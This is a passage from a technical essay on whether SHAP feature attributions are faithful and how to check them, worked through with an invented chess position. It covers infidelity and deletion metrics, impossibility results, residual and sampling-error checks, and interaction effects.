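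But the lone values are right on seven of the eight boards. If we add up the sizes of the errors instead of their squares, the lone values miss by 6 pawns in total and the Shapley values by 10. Neither list minimises the worst error. The attributions 4.5, 4.5 and −8 also sum to 1 and are never wrong by more than 3 pawns, which is the smallest worst error an exact-sum list can have here.

With more pieces, the Shapley kernel no longer weights the boards equally, so another list with an exact sum can have a lower squared error over all the boards than the Shapley values do.

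Every exact-sum list fails on this position because of interaction effects. If we split the pieces into two groups, the list's predictions for the two groups must add up to the base value plus the output, which is 0 + 1 = 1. The engine's values for A and B together and for C alone add up to 12 − 5 = 7. The predictions of any exact-sum list for those two boards are therefore off by at least 6 pawns in total.

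Dropping the requirement of an exact sum improves the fit a little. The raw Banzhaf values, which are the best additive fit to all eight boards, have a squared error of 18, but they give the wrong value for the position the player is looking at.

### Scoring an explanation

With more than about 14 pieces, nobody can fill in the whole table. The most direct substitute is to sample some coalitions that weren't used to compute the attributions, get the model's output for each, and average the squared errors of the attributions' predictions.

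Infidelity is a more general version of this. As Sarpong and Commey define it, someone draws random changes $I$ to the input and compares the change in output that the attributions predict with the actual change:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i I_i\,\phi_i - \bigl[f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

For pieces on a board, $I_i$ is 1 if the change removes piece $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum is the total attribution of the removed pieces. Lower scores are better. The result depends heavily on which changes are in the draw:

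| Attributions of A, B and C | Infidelity, removing one piece | Infidelity, removing any group of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 4, 4, −7 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Lone values: 3, 3, −5 | 12 | 5.1 |
| Removal effects: 3, 3, −11 | 0 | 15.4 |

Removal effects score perfectly when only one piece is removed at a time, because that is what they measure. They score worst of the three when any group can be removed. For a given set of changes, the attributions with the lowest infidelity solve a least-squares problem, so the choice of changes largely determines which attributions score best.

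Deletion and insertion curves use only the order of the attributions. For a deletion curve, one removes features from the actual input one at a time, starting with the largest attribution, and records the output, which should fall quickly. An insertion curve adds the features to the empty input in the same order, and the output should rise quickly. In the invented position, removing A, then B, then C takes the evaluation from 1 to −2, then −5, then 0. All three lists in the table above produce this curve because they all put A and B ahead of C.

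The curve does reveal a flaw in the removal effects rescaled to sum to 1. They rank C above A and B, but removing C first raises the evaluation from 1 to 12, when it should fall.

Correlation is another common choice. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* uses the Faithfulness Estimate, which perturbs features and scores how well the attributions correlate with the changes in the prediction, from −1 to 1. Multiplying all the attributions by ten wouldn't change the correlation. If each perturbation removes one piece, every list that gives A and B the same amount and C less gets a perfect 1.

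Shanklin and colleagues put eight of these measures into a common form and prove that three of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model with four features outputs 20, and removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

- The attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1 match those drops, so they have zero infidelity for single removals. But their top two features, kept on their own, preserve only 1 of the 20 points.
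- The attributions 2, 4, 3 and 1 put features 2 and 3 on top, and these two preserve 7 points. This is the best of the three lists on "sufficiency", which tests whether the top features are enough to keep the output high.
- The attributions 2, 1, 4 and 3 put features 3 and 4 on top. Removing both lowers the output by 19 points, the best result on "comprehensiveness", which tests how much the output falls without the top features.

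Some evaluations also check whether the attributions add up to the output, but Sarpong and Commey note that methods with local accuracy pass this check trivially.

### Tests on unnatural inputs

All these measures run the model on altered inputs, and critics object that the output may change because the inputs are unusual rather than because information is missing. For example, an image classifier that was never trained on photographs with grey holes might give a lower score because of the holes themselves.

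In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, varying what replaced the deleted pixels, such as zeros, noise or a local average. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but for a bad reason: it favoured the methods that most quickly made the image resemble the classifier's usual inputs. Insertion starts from an image made only of replacement pixels, and 80% of the insertion score came from images far from those inputs.

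Picard and colleagues prove that even for a linear model, which methods do best on the deletion test depends on the replacement. If the model adds up terms $w_i x_i$, setting feature $i$ to zero removes the whole term, so the best order depends on $w_i x_i$, which is what Integrated Gradients gives with zero as the reference. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the term by $w_i/2$ on average, so the best order depends on the gradient $w_i$ alone. The two methods differ because they describe different changes to the input, not because either is wrong about the model.

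Picard and colleagues also found that none of the usual replacements removed information well without making the images unnatural. They instead construct a replacement image for each model that leaves the model's last hidden layer inactive. This improves the trade-off but requires access to the network's internals.

Sarpong and Commey describe a different remedy, called remove-and-retrain. It hides the features with the largest attributions throughout the training data, trains a new model on what is left, and checks how much accuracy falls compared with hiding features at random. Inputs with hidden features are no longer unusual for the new model, because it was trained on them. But the new model may use different features from the original. If two features carry the same information, retraining can make up for the loss of one of them, even if the original model relied on it entirely. Retraining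 is also impossible for a chess player who has access only to an engine's scores.

Recent papers tend to state the limits of their scores instead of looking for a neutral test. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) treats its faithfulness scores as valid only under its own protocol for altering images, since any choice of alterations biases the result. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that two methods may remove different amounts of information from a text in the same test, which can unfairly penalise one of them. It corrects the scores for the expected loss of information.

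SHAP's Shapley values average over the same kind of unnatural boards that the faithfulness test uses. Someone who distrusts a faithfulness score because the engine has to evaluate odd positions should distrust the attributions for the same reason.

### Three positions with one explanation

An exact sum does not settle what a reader can infer from the attributions. The next table compares the invented position with two others. In the second, the pieces are worth 4, 4 and −7 regardless of what else is on the board. In the third, A and B obstruct each other. C is a black piece that does great damage when White has little else on the board, but it hems in its own king when A and B are both present.

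| Pieces | Invented position | Fixed values | C hems in its king |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −10 |
| A, B | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| A, C | −2 | −3 | −8 |
| B, C | −2 | −3 | −8 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **4, 4, −7** | **4, 4, −7** | **4, 4, −7** |
| **Gain for White if C goes** | **11** | **7** | **−1** |

All three positions have a base value of 0, an output of 1 and the same attributions, so a player who sees only the explanation can't tell whether capturing C would gain White 11 pawns, gain 7, or lose 1.

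With 14 removable pieces, the engine has 16,384 coalition values, while the explanation has 15 numbers, counting the base value. A huge variety of tables of coalition values must therefore share each explanation. The example shows that these tables can differ even on whether removing C would help White.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for models with continuous features. It covers any attribution method that is both linear and complete (their word for an exact sum), such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

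A model with one feature shows the idea. Suppose the reference value is 0, the explained input is 1, and there are two candidate models:

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12 \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in $x$ raises the output of $f_1$ and lowers the output of $f_2$. If the method is also linear, the example extends to many features, because adding one-feature models like these together also adds their attributions.

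The theorem is about questions with two possible answers, such as whether raising a certain feature a little would raise the output. Take any rule that reads the attributions and answers yes or no, perhaps with some randomness. Its sensitivity is its lowest chance of saying yes among all the models for which yes is correct, and its specificity is its lowest chance of saying no among all the models for which no is correct. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

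$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

In the worst case, the attributions are no more useful than random guessing. A person who ignores them and says yes with probability $q$ has a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1 - q$, which already sum to 1.

The proof only works if the class of possible models includes functions like $f_2$, which behave one way near the input and compensate for it further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Linear models don't, and for them, dividing an attribution by the feature's distance from the reference gives the slope, which answers the question. The proof also needs at least one reference point outside the small neighbourhood that the question is about, because the compensation has to happen there.

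Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical tasks. In recourse, a person refused a loan, for example, wants to know which changes would improve the model's score. In the detection of spurious features, a developer wants to know whether the model responds to something it should ignore. Attributions can mislead the developer in both directions. A feature gets an attribution of zero if its effect rises and then falls back to its starting level, even though the output may be changing steeply at the input. With the earlier function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, the feature gets an attribution of 1 at $x = 2$, but small changes to it don't affect the output.

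The theorem proves only that there are models on which these methods fail, and nobody might ever train such a model in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing at these tasks there too.

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding on the question first and then testing the model directly. For example, evaluating the model at many slightly higher incomes can show whether a small increase in income would help an applicant. The number of evaluations needed depends on how rare the revealing inputs are. If they make up a thousandth of the neighbourhood, it takes about 3,000 random draws to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one. Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee that requires about 20,000 evaluations, which is a lot for one question but not many more than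 an exact SHAP explanation with 14 features needs.

In chess, the direct approach can take very little compute, since finding the effect of removing a piece requires only one extra evaluation. The theorem concerns small changes to continuous features, so it doesn't cover removing pieces, but the table of three positions shows the same thing for pieces without a theorem.

### Credit or forecast?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that Shapley's rule divides an amount a group has already earned, so attributions were never meant as forecasts. When four friends split a restaurant bill, nobody expects each person's share to equal the amount the bill would have fallen if that person had stayed at home. On this view, $f_1$ and $f_2$ should get the same attribution, because in both the feature took the output from 0 to 1.

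I think this reply would be fully convincing if people used attributions only to divide an output among features. If attributions imply nothing about other inputs, then nothing the model does on those inputs can show that they are wrong, and the only remaining reasons to trust them are the axioms and the choice of coalition values.

Shanklin and colleagues examine the use of attributions in lending, where readers do act on the numbers. American lenders must state the principal reasons for rejecting an applicant. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing them by Shapley values, with an approved applicant as the reference. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently of everything else. The Shapley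 values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a lender giving two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

Giving each factor 2 is a sensible way to divide the credit, since giving each the full 4 would count their joint effect twice. Shanklin and colleagues also don't conclude that lenders should rank factors by the effect of changing them one at a time. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so both would drop off the list. They argue that the purpose of the notice can't be derived from the axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance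 measures* argues more broadly that Shapley values aren't naturally suited to what people need from explanations.

### Disagreement between methods and between models

Different methods often give very different explanations of the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. This doesn't by itself show that any of the methods is wrong, since they may describe different changes to the input. Agreement would also be weak evidence that the methods are right, because methods that use the same rule for treating a feature as absent can share that rule's faults.

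A separate problem appears when one method explains several models trained on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, so a feature that is more important in a model ranks higher.
- It is stable, so the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure can produce.
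- It is complete, so it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

"Complete" here is unrelated to an exact sum. A feature's importance is also a single number for a whole model, such as the average size of its SHAP values over a dataset, rather than an attribution for one input.

The four-line proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models. Caraker and colleagues have checked the proof by computer.

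That assumption already contains nearly all of the result. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee it, since a training procedure that always returns the same model would violate it. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds when training has some randomness and treats the correlated features alike. They report that retraining changed the order of features in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their more precise predictions need further assumptions and fit less well. For boosted trees and a correlation of 0.9, their basic formula predicts that the favoured feature gets 5.3 times as many splits as the others in its group, but the measured ratio was 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

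The result would apply just as well to a perfect measure of how much each model uses each feature, so it is not an objection to SHAP in particular. If one model relies on income and another on the ratio of debt to income, faithful explanations of the two have to differ. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the importance scores over 25 or more models and reporting ties, which is useful for someone who wants to know what this kind of model generally learns. But someone turned down by a particular model needs to know about that model, and a player analysing a game with one version of an engine needs to know about that version.

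Caraker and colleagues also wrongly describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. SHAP has both, and the theorem is about what a reader can infer from methods that have both.

Retraining a medical model can change its attributions a great deal. *Signal or noise?* (2026) computes attributions for neural networks that classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds all performed well, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52. It was only 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the signal should matter. Researchers using the attributions to learn which parts of a heartbeat indicate disease would get a different answer from each network.

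Attributions can mislead such researchers even when every network agrees. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) points to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity the model predicts but still help the prediction. Suppose one sensor reads the true value plus some interference, and a second sensor reads only the interference. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give the second sensor a nonzero attribution, and a deletion test supports them because the output changes when that reading does. These attributions are faithful to the model, but it would be wrong to infer from them that the second sensor measures the true value.

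## Checking the attributions of a black-box model

Someone who can only query a model can still test whether a list of attributions has the properties that its method should guarantee. Some properties take far more queries than others. For a chess position with 14 removable pieces, an engine has to evaluate this many boards:

| Property | Boards to evaluate | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
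| Local accuracy | 2 | whether the attributions add up for this position |
| Missingness | 0 | whether captured pieces get zero |
| Symmetry | 8,192 for each pair of pieces | whether the two pieces are interchangeable and must get equal attributions |
| Consistency | 16,384 in each of two engines | whether a piece's effect is at least as large on every board in one engine, so that its attribution there must not be smaller |

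Testing can't prove that attributions always satisfy a property, however many tests they pass, though a single failure shows that they don't. Missingness doesn't need testing in Spinnato's study because the only features are pieces still on the board.

### The residual

To check local accuracy, subtract the base value and all the attributions from the output:

$$r = f(x) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i$$

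The result, called the residual, should be zero apart from rounding. Querying the model for both $f(x)$ and the base value is better than copying them from the explanation. An author who can choose the base value after assigning the attributions can make the residual zero for any list of attributions. In chess, the base value comes from querying the model on a board with only the kings.

The tolerance should match the precision of the numbers. If a diagram prints winning chances to two decimals, each printed number can be off by up to 0.005. With 14 printed attributions, a printed output and a base value of exactly 0.5, rounding alone can leave a residual of up to 0.075. Someone with the unrounded numbers can use a stricter tolerance, such as one millionth.

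A large residual sometimes only means that the attributions and the model's output are in different units. TreeExplainer, the SHAP library's tool for tree models, explains a model's raw output by default. According to the SHAP documentation, this is the log odds for a yes-or-no classifier built with XGBoost, a program for training tree models. If the base value is −1 and the attributions total 2, the log odds are 1 and the probability is 0.73. Subtracting the sum of 1 from the probability would give a residual of −0.27, even though the sum matches the log odds exactly.

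TreeExplainer also compares the sum with the model's output by default, but only when explaining the raw output, not probabilities. Such a check can catch errors like one described in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), where the GPU version of TreeExplainer used incorrect starting scores for models with several classes, which threw off the sums. Version 0.52.0 corrected those scores. The check can also fail because of its own faults, and version 0.47.1 fixed two of them, tolerances that were too tight and an integer overflow.

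Users can switch the check off. A developer on GitHub did so in a project's tests to get around an apparent bug in the library, and noted that the attributions might then be inaccurate. Switching off the check removes the warning but doesn't change the attributions.

### Sums that cannot fail

A residual of zero is informative only if the method could have produced a different one. Kernel SHAP always gives a residual of zero because its regression has to match the output exactly. The R package kernelshap imposes this as an explicit constraint in its code. The course notes *SHAP Computation* recommend enforcing the constraint because it improves the estimates.

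The constraint holds no matter how few boards the program has evaluated. Suppose that, besides the full and empty boards of the invented position, it samples only the board with A alone and the board with B alone. Both are worth 3 pawns, so the regression gives A and B 3 each. C must then get 1 − 3 − 3 = −5, although its Shapley value is −7. The residual is zero even though the program has evaluated C only with both white pieces on the board.

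The library's KernelExplainer makes the problem worse by selecting only the top ten features, which the SHAP documentation says has been the default since version 0.47.0. On a board with 14 removable pieces, four would get attributions of zero even if they mattered, and the other ten would still add up to the whole difference. The default number of evaluations is 2,048 plus twice the number of features. For this board that is 2,076, about an eighth of its coalitions.

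Spinnato used SamplingExplainer, which estimates each feature's average effect from random samples. If the samples differ between features, the changes no longer follow a common order in which the intermediate outputs cancel, so the raw estimates may not add up. PlexusOne warns users of this in the documentation for its own sampling program. But the SHAP documentation guarantees that each row of SamplingExplainer's attributions sums to the output minus the base value, so the library must correct the raw estimates before returning them.

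Suppose the raw estimates for A, B and C are 5.4, 3.4 and −6.6. They sum to 2.2 instead of 1, leaving a residual of −1.2. A correction that spreads the residual equally subtracts 0.4 from each estimate, giving 5, 3 and −7, which sum to 1. But if the Shapley values are 4, 4 and −7, the corrected estimate for A is still too high by 1 and the one for B too low by 1.

Correcting the sum is reasonable because the true Shapley values add up to the corrected sum. Correcting every estimate by the same amount can therefore never increase the total squared error, and here it reduces the error from 2.48 to 2. But the correction also removes the residual of −1.2, which was a sign that the estimates were poor. A program that corrects its estimates should therefore report the residual from before the correction.

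### Testing symmetry and consistency

The estimated attributions of 5, 3 and −7 fail a symmetry test. Four boards are enough to confirm that A and B are interchangeable, so their attributions should be equal, but they differ by 2.

Sampling whole orders can produce the same estimate without any correction. If a program draws three orders, and exactly one is B, A, C and none is A, B, C, it gets 5, 3 and −7. This happens in about 22% of three-order draws. The failure is then due to chance, and a larger sample would bring the attributions of A and B together.

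More sampling doesn't help when the asymmetry comes from the method. The notebook *Exact explainers* uses 1,000 rows of data with two yes-or-no features:

| First feature | Second feature | Rows | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 100 |

Two decision trees trained on these data give the same prediction for every input. One splits on the first feature at the top, and the other on the second. For the input (1, 1), TreeExplainer attributes 32.5 to the first feature and 17.5 to the second in one tree, and the reverse in the other. Both pairs add up to 50, which is the output of 100 minus the base value of 50. Evaluating every coalition of features gives each feature 25 in both trees.

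The cause is the rule for absence. Without a background dataset, TreeExplainer follows the tree and, wherever it splits on an absent feature, averages the branches by their numbers of training rows. If only the top feature is present, the path leads to a branch where 400 of 500 rows have a target of 100 and the rest 50, an average of 90. If only the lower feature is present, both branches of the top split stay open with equal weight, and the average of 50 and 100 is 75. The top feature therefore gets

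$$\tfrac12(90-50) + \tfrac12(100-75) = 32.5$$

In effect, TreeExplainer applies the conditional rule to the top feature and the marginal rule to the lower one. Applying either rule to both features would give 25 each. The additivity check can't detect this mixing of rules, but querying the model at (0, 1) and (1, 0) can give reason to suspect it, because the output is 50 at both points and the data are also symmetric in the two features.

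Consistency is harder to test because it compares two models. Suppose a rook's attribution is 0.30 for Stockfish and 0.25 for Leela. This violates consistency only if the rook's effect is at least as large in Leela for every coalition of the other pieces. With 14 pieces, there are 8,192 such coalitions, and if even one is an exception, consistency doesn't constrain the two attributions. For two real engines, the rook's effect will usually be larger in Stockfish for some coalitions and larger in Leela for others, so comparing their attributions can show how the engines differ but doesn't test the method's consistency. Shapley values are guaranteed to be consistent because the weights in Shapley's formula are positive.

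One test uses a second model, a small program that calls the engine and adds one pawn to its evaluation whenever A is on the board. A's attribution should rise from 4 to 5, and the other two should stay the same. Estimates can fail this test by chance if they come from separate random samples, but not if they use the same orders for both models and the choice of orders doesn't depend on the outputs.

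### How large is the sampling error?

The surest way to measure sampling error is to compare the estimates with full enumeration on inputs with few features. In the invented position, A changes the value by 9 pawns in one order out of six and by 3 in the rest, so the variance of a single draw is 5. With $m$ random orders, the standard error of A's attribution is

$$\sqrt{5/m}$$

The sampling error is about 1.3 pawns with three orders and 0.1 with 500. Full enumeration needs only eight boards and has no sampling error, so there is no reason to sample for a position this small.

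Spinnato allowed SamplingExplainer at most 10,000 evaluations per position. A position with 14 removable pieces has 16,384 possible boards, so its attributions can't come from evaluating every board. A position with 13 removable pieces has 8,192, but a random sample of 10,000 can still repeat some boards and miss others.

If the program divides 10,000 evaluations equally among 14 pieces, each piece gets about 357 comparisons of a board with and without it. If a piece's effect has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points from board to board, the standard error of its attribution is about 1.1 points, so a one-point difference between two pieces could easily be sampling error.

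The actual number of evaluations may have been smaller. Spinnato reports five minutes for 14 pieces, which is enough time for only 3,000 consecutive tenth-of-a-second searches, unless many ended early or several ran at once.

When full enumeration takes too much computation, one can repeat the calculation with different random seeds and see how much the results vary. The kernelshap package automatically does something similar. It repeats the regression on new batches of coalitions, estimates standard errors from the differences between batches, and stops when those errors are small enough. The package has also offered exact calculation for up to 14 features since 2023, according to release notes from its publisher, ModelOriented. It no longer reports standard errors in exact mode because they were always zero.

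Repeated runs and standard errors don't reveal mistakes that recur every time. TreeExplainer would return 32.5 and 17.5 for the same tree on every run, with no spread.

Newer estimators get more accuracy from the same number of evaluations. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates (2023)* also estimates a second quantity whose exact value is known and whose sampling error tends to move with that of the Shapley estimate. The error in the second quantity can then be measured and used to help correct the Shapley estimate. This reduced the variance by up to 90% for dozens of features and made feature rankings more consistent between runs. A 90% reduction in variance makes the typical error about a third as large, which would otherwise take ten times as many samples.

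Other improvements concern which coalitions to evaluate. Sampling them by leverage, a measure of how strongly each one can influence the regression, roughly halves the error of the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP. With this sampling, the number of evaluations needed for accurate estimates provably grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The kernelshap package now always samples a coalition together with its complement, the features it leaves out.

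### When the engine's scores vary

Evaluating every coalition removes sampling error, but the coalition values can still be inaccurate. A chess engine scores a position by searching possible continuations, and a longer search can change the score. Spinnato gave Stockfish five seconds for the original position and a tenth of a second for each reduced board.

Suppose White's published winning chance is 60%, from a five-second search, but a search of a tenth of a second gives 56%. The attributions can add up to only one of these. If the calculation uses 56% for the full board, the residual against the published figure is 4 percentage points. If it uses 60%, the attributions add up to the published figure, but the extra 4 points come from the longer search and not from any piece. In Shapley's formula, the full board has a weight of $1/n$ in every attribution, so each of 14 pieces, white or black,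 gets about 0.3 points too much. The effect of removing a single piece would be off by the whole 4 points.

Random errors on individual boards matter less for Shapley values. If each board's value has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the program evaluates each board once and stores the result, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi_i) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}$$

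For 14 pieces, this gives each Shapley value a standard deviation of about $0.15\,\sigma$. A removal effect is the difference between the scores of just two boards, so its standard deviation is about $1.4\,\sigma$. If the engine's scores typically vary by 2 percentage points, the Shapley values vary by about 0.3 points and the removal effects by about 2.8.

Errors that affect many boards in the same direction don't average out. If a short search misses a slow winning plan on every board where White has a certain passed pawn, the pawn's attribution will be too low however many boards the program evaluates, even though the attributions will still add up exactly. One can look for such errors by recalculating the attributions for a small position with ten times the search time and seeing which ones change.

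Time limits also make results hard to reproduce, because the same engine searches further on a faster or less busy computer. Limiting the number of positions searched instead of the time, running the engine on one processor core, and clearing its memory between boards largely avoid this problem.

### Models with known answers

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested explanation methods on models whose formulas reveal the right answer. Each model adds up several terms, and each term uses one or more features. One example is

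$$x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1}$$

The value of each term is known exactly, but there is no single correct way to split a term like $x_4/x_1$ between its two features. Carmichael and Scheirer's MatchEffects algorithm therefore groups features that occur in the same terms and compares the sum of each group's attributions with the sum of its terms.

In a test of five explanation methods on 2,000 synthetic models, the errors of all five grew as the models had more features, more interactions, and interactions between more features. SHAP did best. LIME seemed to improve on models with more features only because it failed to explain many of the complicated ones, so its average covered mostly simpler models.

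Carmichael and Scheirer also trained seven models on four real datasets and measured errors by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists have the same proportions and 1 when they are perpendicular. SHAP's average error ranged from 0.000 to 0.049 and LIME's from 0.062 to 0.949. They then checked whether the methods whose contributions summed closest to the model's output also had the most accurate contributions. The rank correlation ranged from 0.2 to 1 across the seven models, so a sum close to the output was an unreliable sign of accurate contributions.

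The test's design favours SHAP. Because Shapley values are linear, the marginal rule gives each term's value only to the features in that term. Carmichael and Scheirer added back the average value of each term, so exact SHAP values would have had no error, and any error in the SHAP values they tested came from estimation.

LIME's coefficients, by contrast, are slopes, which Carmichael and Scheirer multiplied by the feature's value. For the term $x^2$ at $x = 3$, the slope is 6 and the product is 18, but the term equals 9, so even a perfect local slope would count as an error. SHAPR, a method that uses the conditional rule, had errors of 0.111 to 0.209. Some error is expected, because the conditional rule moves credit between correlated features even when they share no term.

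MatchEffects also can't test how a method divides an interaction. In the invented position, all three pieces interact, so they form one group. The test compares only their total with the output, so the estimate of 5, 3 and −7 would get a perfect score. Carmichael and Scheirer avoided this extreme case by requiring more than one group in their trained models, but they still didn't test the division within each group.

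When a model has few enough features to compute exact Shapley values by enumeration, researchers now commonly test new estimators against those values. Vidal and Ferry (2026) make the general case for this approach in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. They class local explanation methods as heuristics and point out that heuristics can be compared with known optima or bounds, at least on small problems.

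A chess programmer can run such tests by replacing the engine with a simple function. If the function counts material, with 5 for a white rook and −9 for a black queen, every piece's attribution should equal its material value in every position. Any other result points to a programming error or to a rule for illegal boards that distorts the values. This test won't reveal sampling error, because each piece has the same effect in every order. To check for that, the programmer can use the eight values of the invented position, since only an accurate estimate will return 4, 4 and −7.

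### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use additive attributions. Under it, researchers would state the mathematical choices behind their numbers, which Sarpong and Commey's survey groups under five headings: the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. For SHAP on a black-box model, the value function and the reference matter most for exactness because they determine the amount that the attributions have to add up to, and readers need to know that amount to interpret an exact sum.

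Estimated attributions need some further details. In a chess study, these would include:

- the engine's version and its search limit for the original position and for the reduced boards
- which evaluation of the original position the attributions add up to
- the residual before any correction, or a note that the method enforces the sum
- how many different boards the engine evaluated, and how many got a default value because they were illegal
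- how much each attribution varied between repeated runs

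## Interactions, or what one number per feature leaves out

A list of attributions can pass every check and still leave out most of what the coalition values contain. In the invented position, the Shapley values 4, 4 and −7 have no sampling error, yet they predict the wrong value for six of the eight boards. They leave out interaction effects, which belong to groups of pieces rather than single pieces.

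### Rebuilding every board from interaction effects

The interaction effect of a coalition $S$ is an alternating sum over all the coalitions inside it:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

For a single piece, this is its value alone minus the base value. For a pair, it is the pair's value minus the two lone values plus the base value, so A and B have an effect of 12 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 6, and A and C have −2 − 3 + 5 + 0 = 0. For all three pieces, the formula subtracts the boards with two pieces and adds back those with one:

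$$m(ABC) = 1 - (12 - 2 - 2) + (3 + 3 - 5) - 0 = -6$$

Together with the lone effects of 3, 3 and −5, these are the numbers used in the proof of Young's theorem.

Adding up the effects inside a coalition gives back its value:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T)$$

We can prove this by substituting the definition of $m(T)$ into the sum. For each coalition $L$ within $S$, the value $v(L)$ then appears once for every $T$ that contains $L$ and lies within $S$, with a plus or minus sign. If $S$ has $r$ more members than $L$, the signs add up to $(1-1)^r$, which is 0 unless $r = 0$, so everything cancels except $v(S)$.

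Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, point out that this relationship, the inclusion-exclusion principle, holds in both directions, so the table of values and the list of effects contain the same information. They also prove that every way of splitting a function into a sum of parts for groups of features corresponds to some rule for removing features. An interaction effect therefore always depends on the removal rule, just as an attribution does.

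### Each effect in equal shares

As the older axioms imply, the Shapley value divides every interaction effect equally among the features involved:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

This also follows from the orders of arrival. The engine's evaluation is a sum of terms $m(T)$, one for each coalition $T$, and each term is added once all members of $T$ are on the board. In any order, the last member of $T$ to arrive gets all the credit for $m(T)$. Each member arrives last in $1/|T|$ of the orders, so its average credit is $m(T)/|T|$.

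In the invented position, the shares again add up to 4 for A and for B, and C gets −5 − 6/3 = −7.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) traces the identity to game theory in the 1990s and lists several researchers who later rediscovered it.

Other scores use the same effects but give each member a different share:

| Score | Share of a pair's effect | Share of a trio's effect | A | B | C |
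|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value alone with the kings | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/3 | 4 | 4 | −7 |
| Removal effect | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −11 |

Only the Shapley shares of an effect always add up to that effect. Adding up the removal effects counts the attack by A and B twice and the block three times, so the total is −5 instead of 1.

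LIME without a penalty fits the same scheme. If it keeps each piece with probability $p$, each member of a group of $s$ features gets a share of $p^{s-1}$, the chance that all the other members are present. Averaged over all $p$ from 0 to 1, this share is $1/s$, the same as in the Shapley value. The Shapley value is therefore the average of LIME's coefficients over all $p$. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, credit a continuous version of this result to the game theorist Guillermo Owen.

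### When one number per feature is enough

An additive explanation can match the model on every coalition only if all group effects, meaning the joint effects of two or more features, are zero. The explanation is a list of effects, with one per feature and none for groups. Each table of coalition values has only one list of effects, so if the explanation reproduces the whole table, the table has no group effects either. Conversely, if there are no group effects, each feature's Shapley value equals its individual effect, and adding these up gives the right value for every coalition.

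A chess program that only counts material meets this condition, but one that accounts for pins, blocks or attacks by two pieces does not. With 14 removable pieces, there are 16,383 interaction effects besides the base value, and Shapley values reduce them to 14 numbers.

The reduction can hide features completely. Suppose two switches control one light, and flipping either of them turns it on, but flipping both leaves it off. If 1 means on, the coalition values are 0 for neither switch, 1 for either alone and 0 for both. The interaction effects are 1, 1 and −2, so each switch gets

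$$\phi_i = 1 - \tfrac{2}{2} = 0$$

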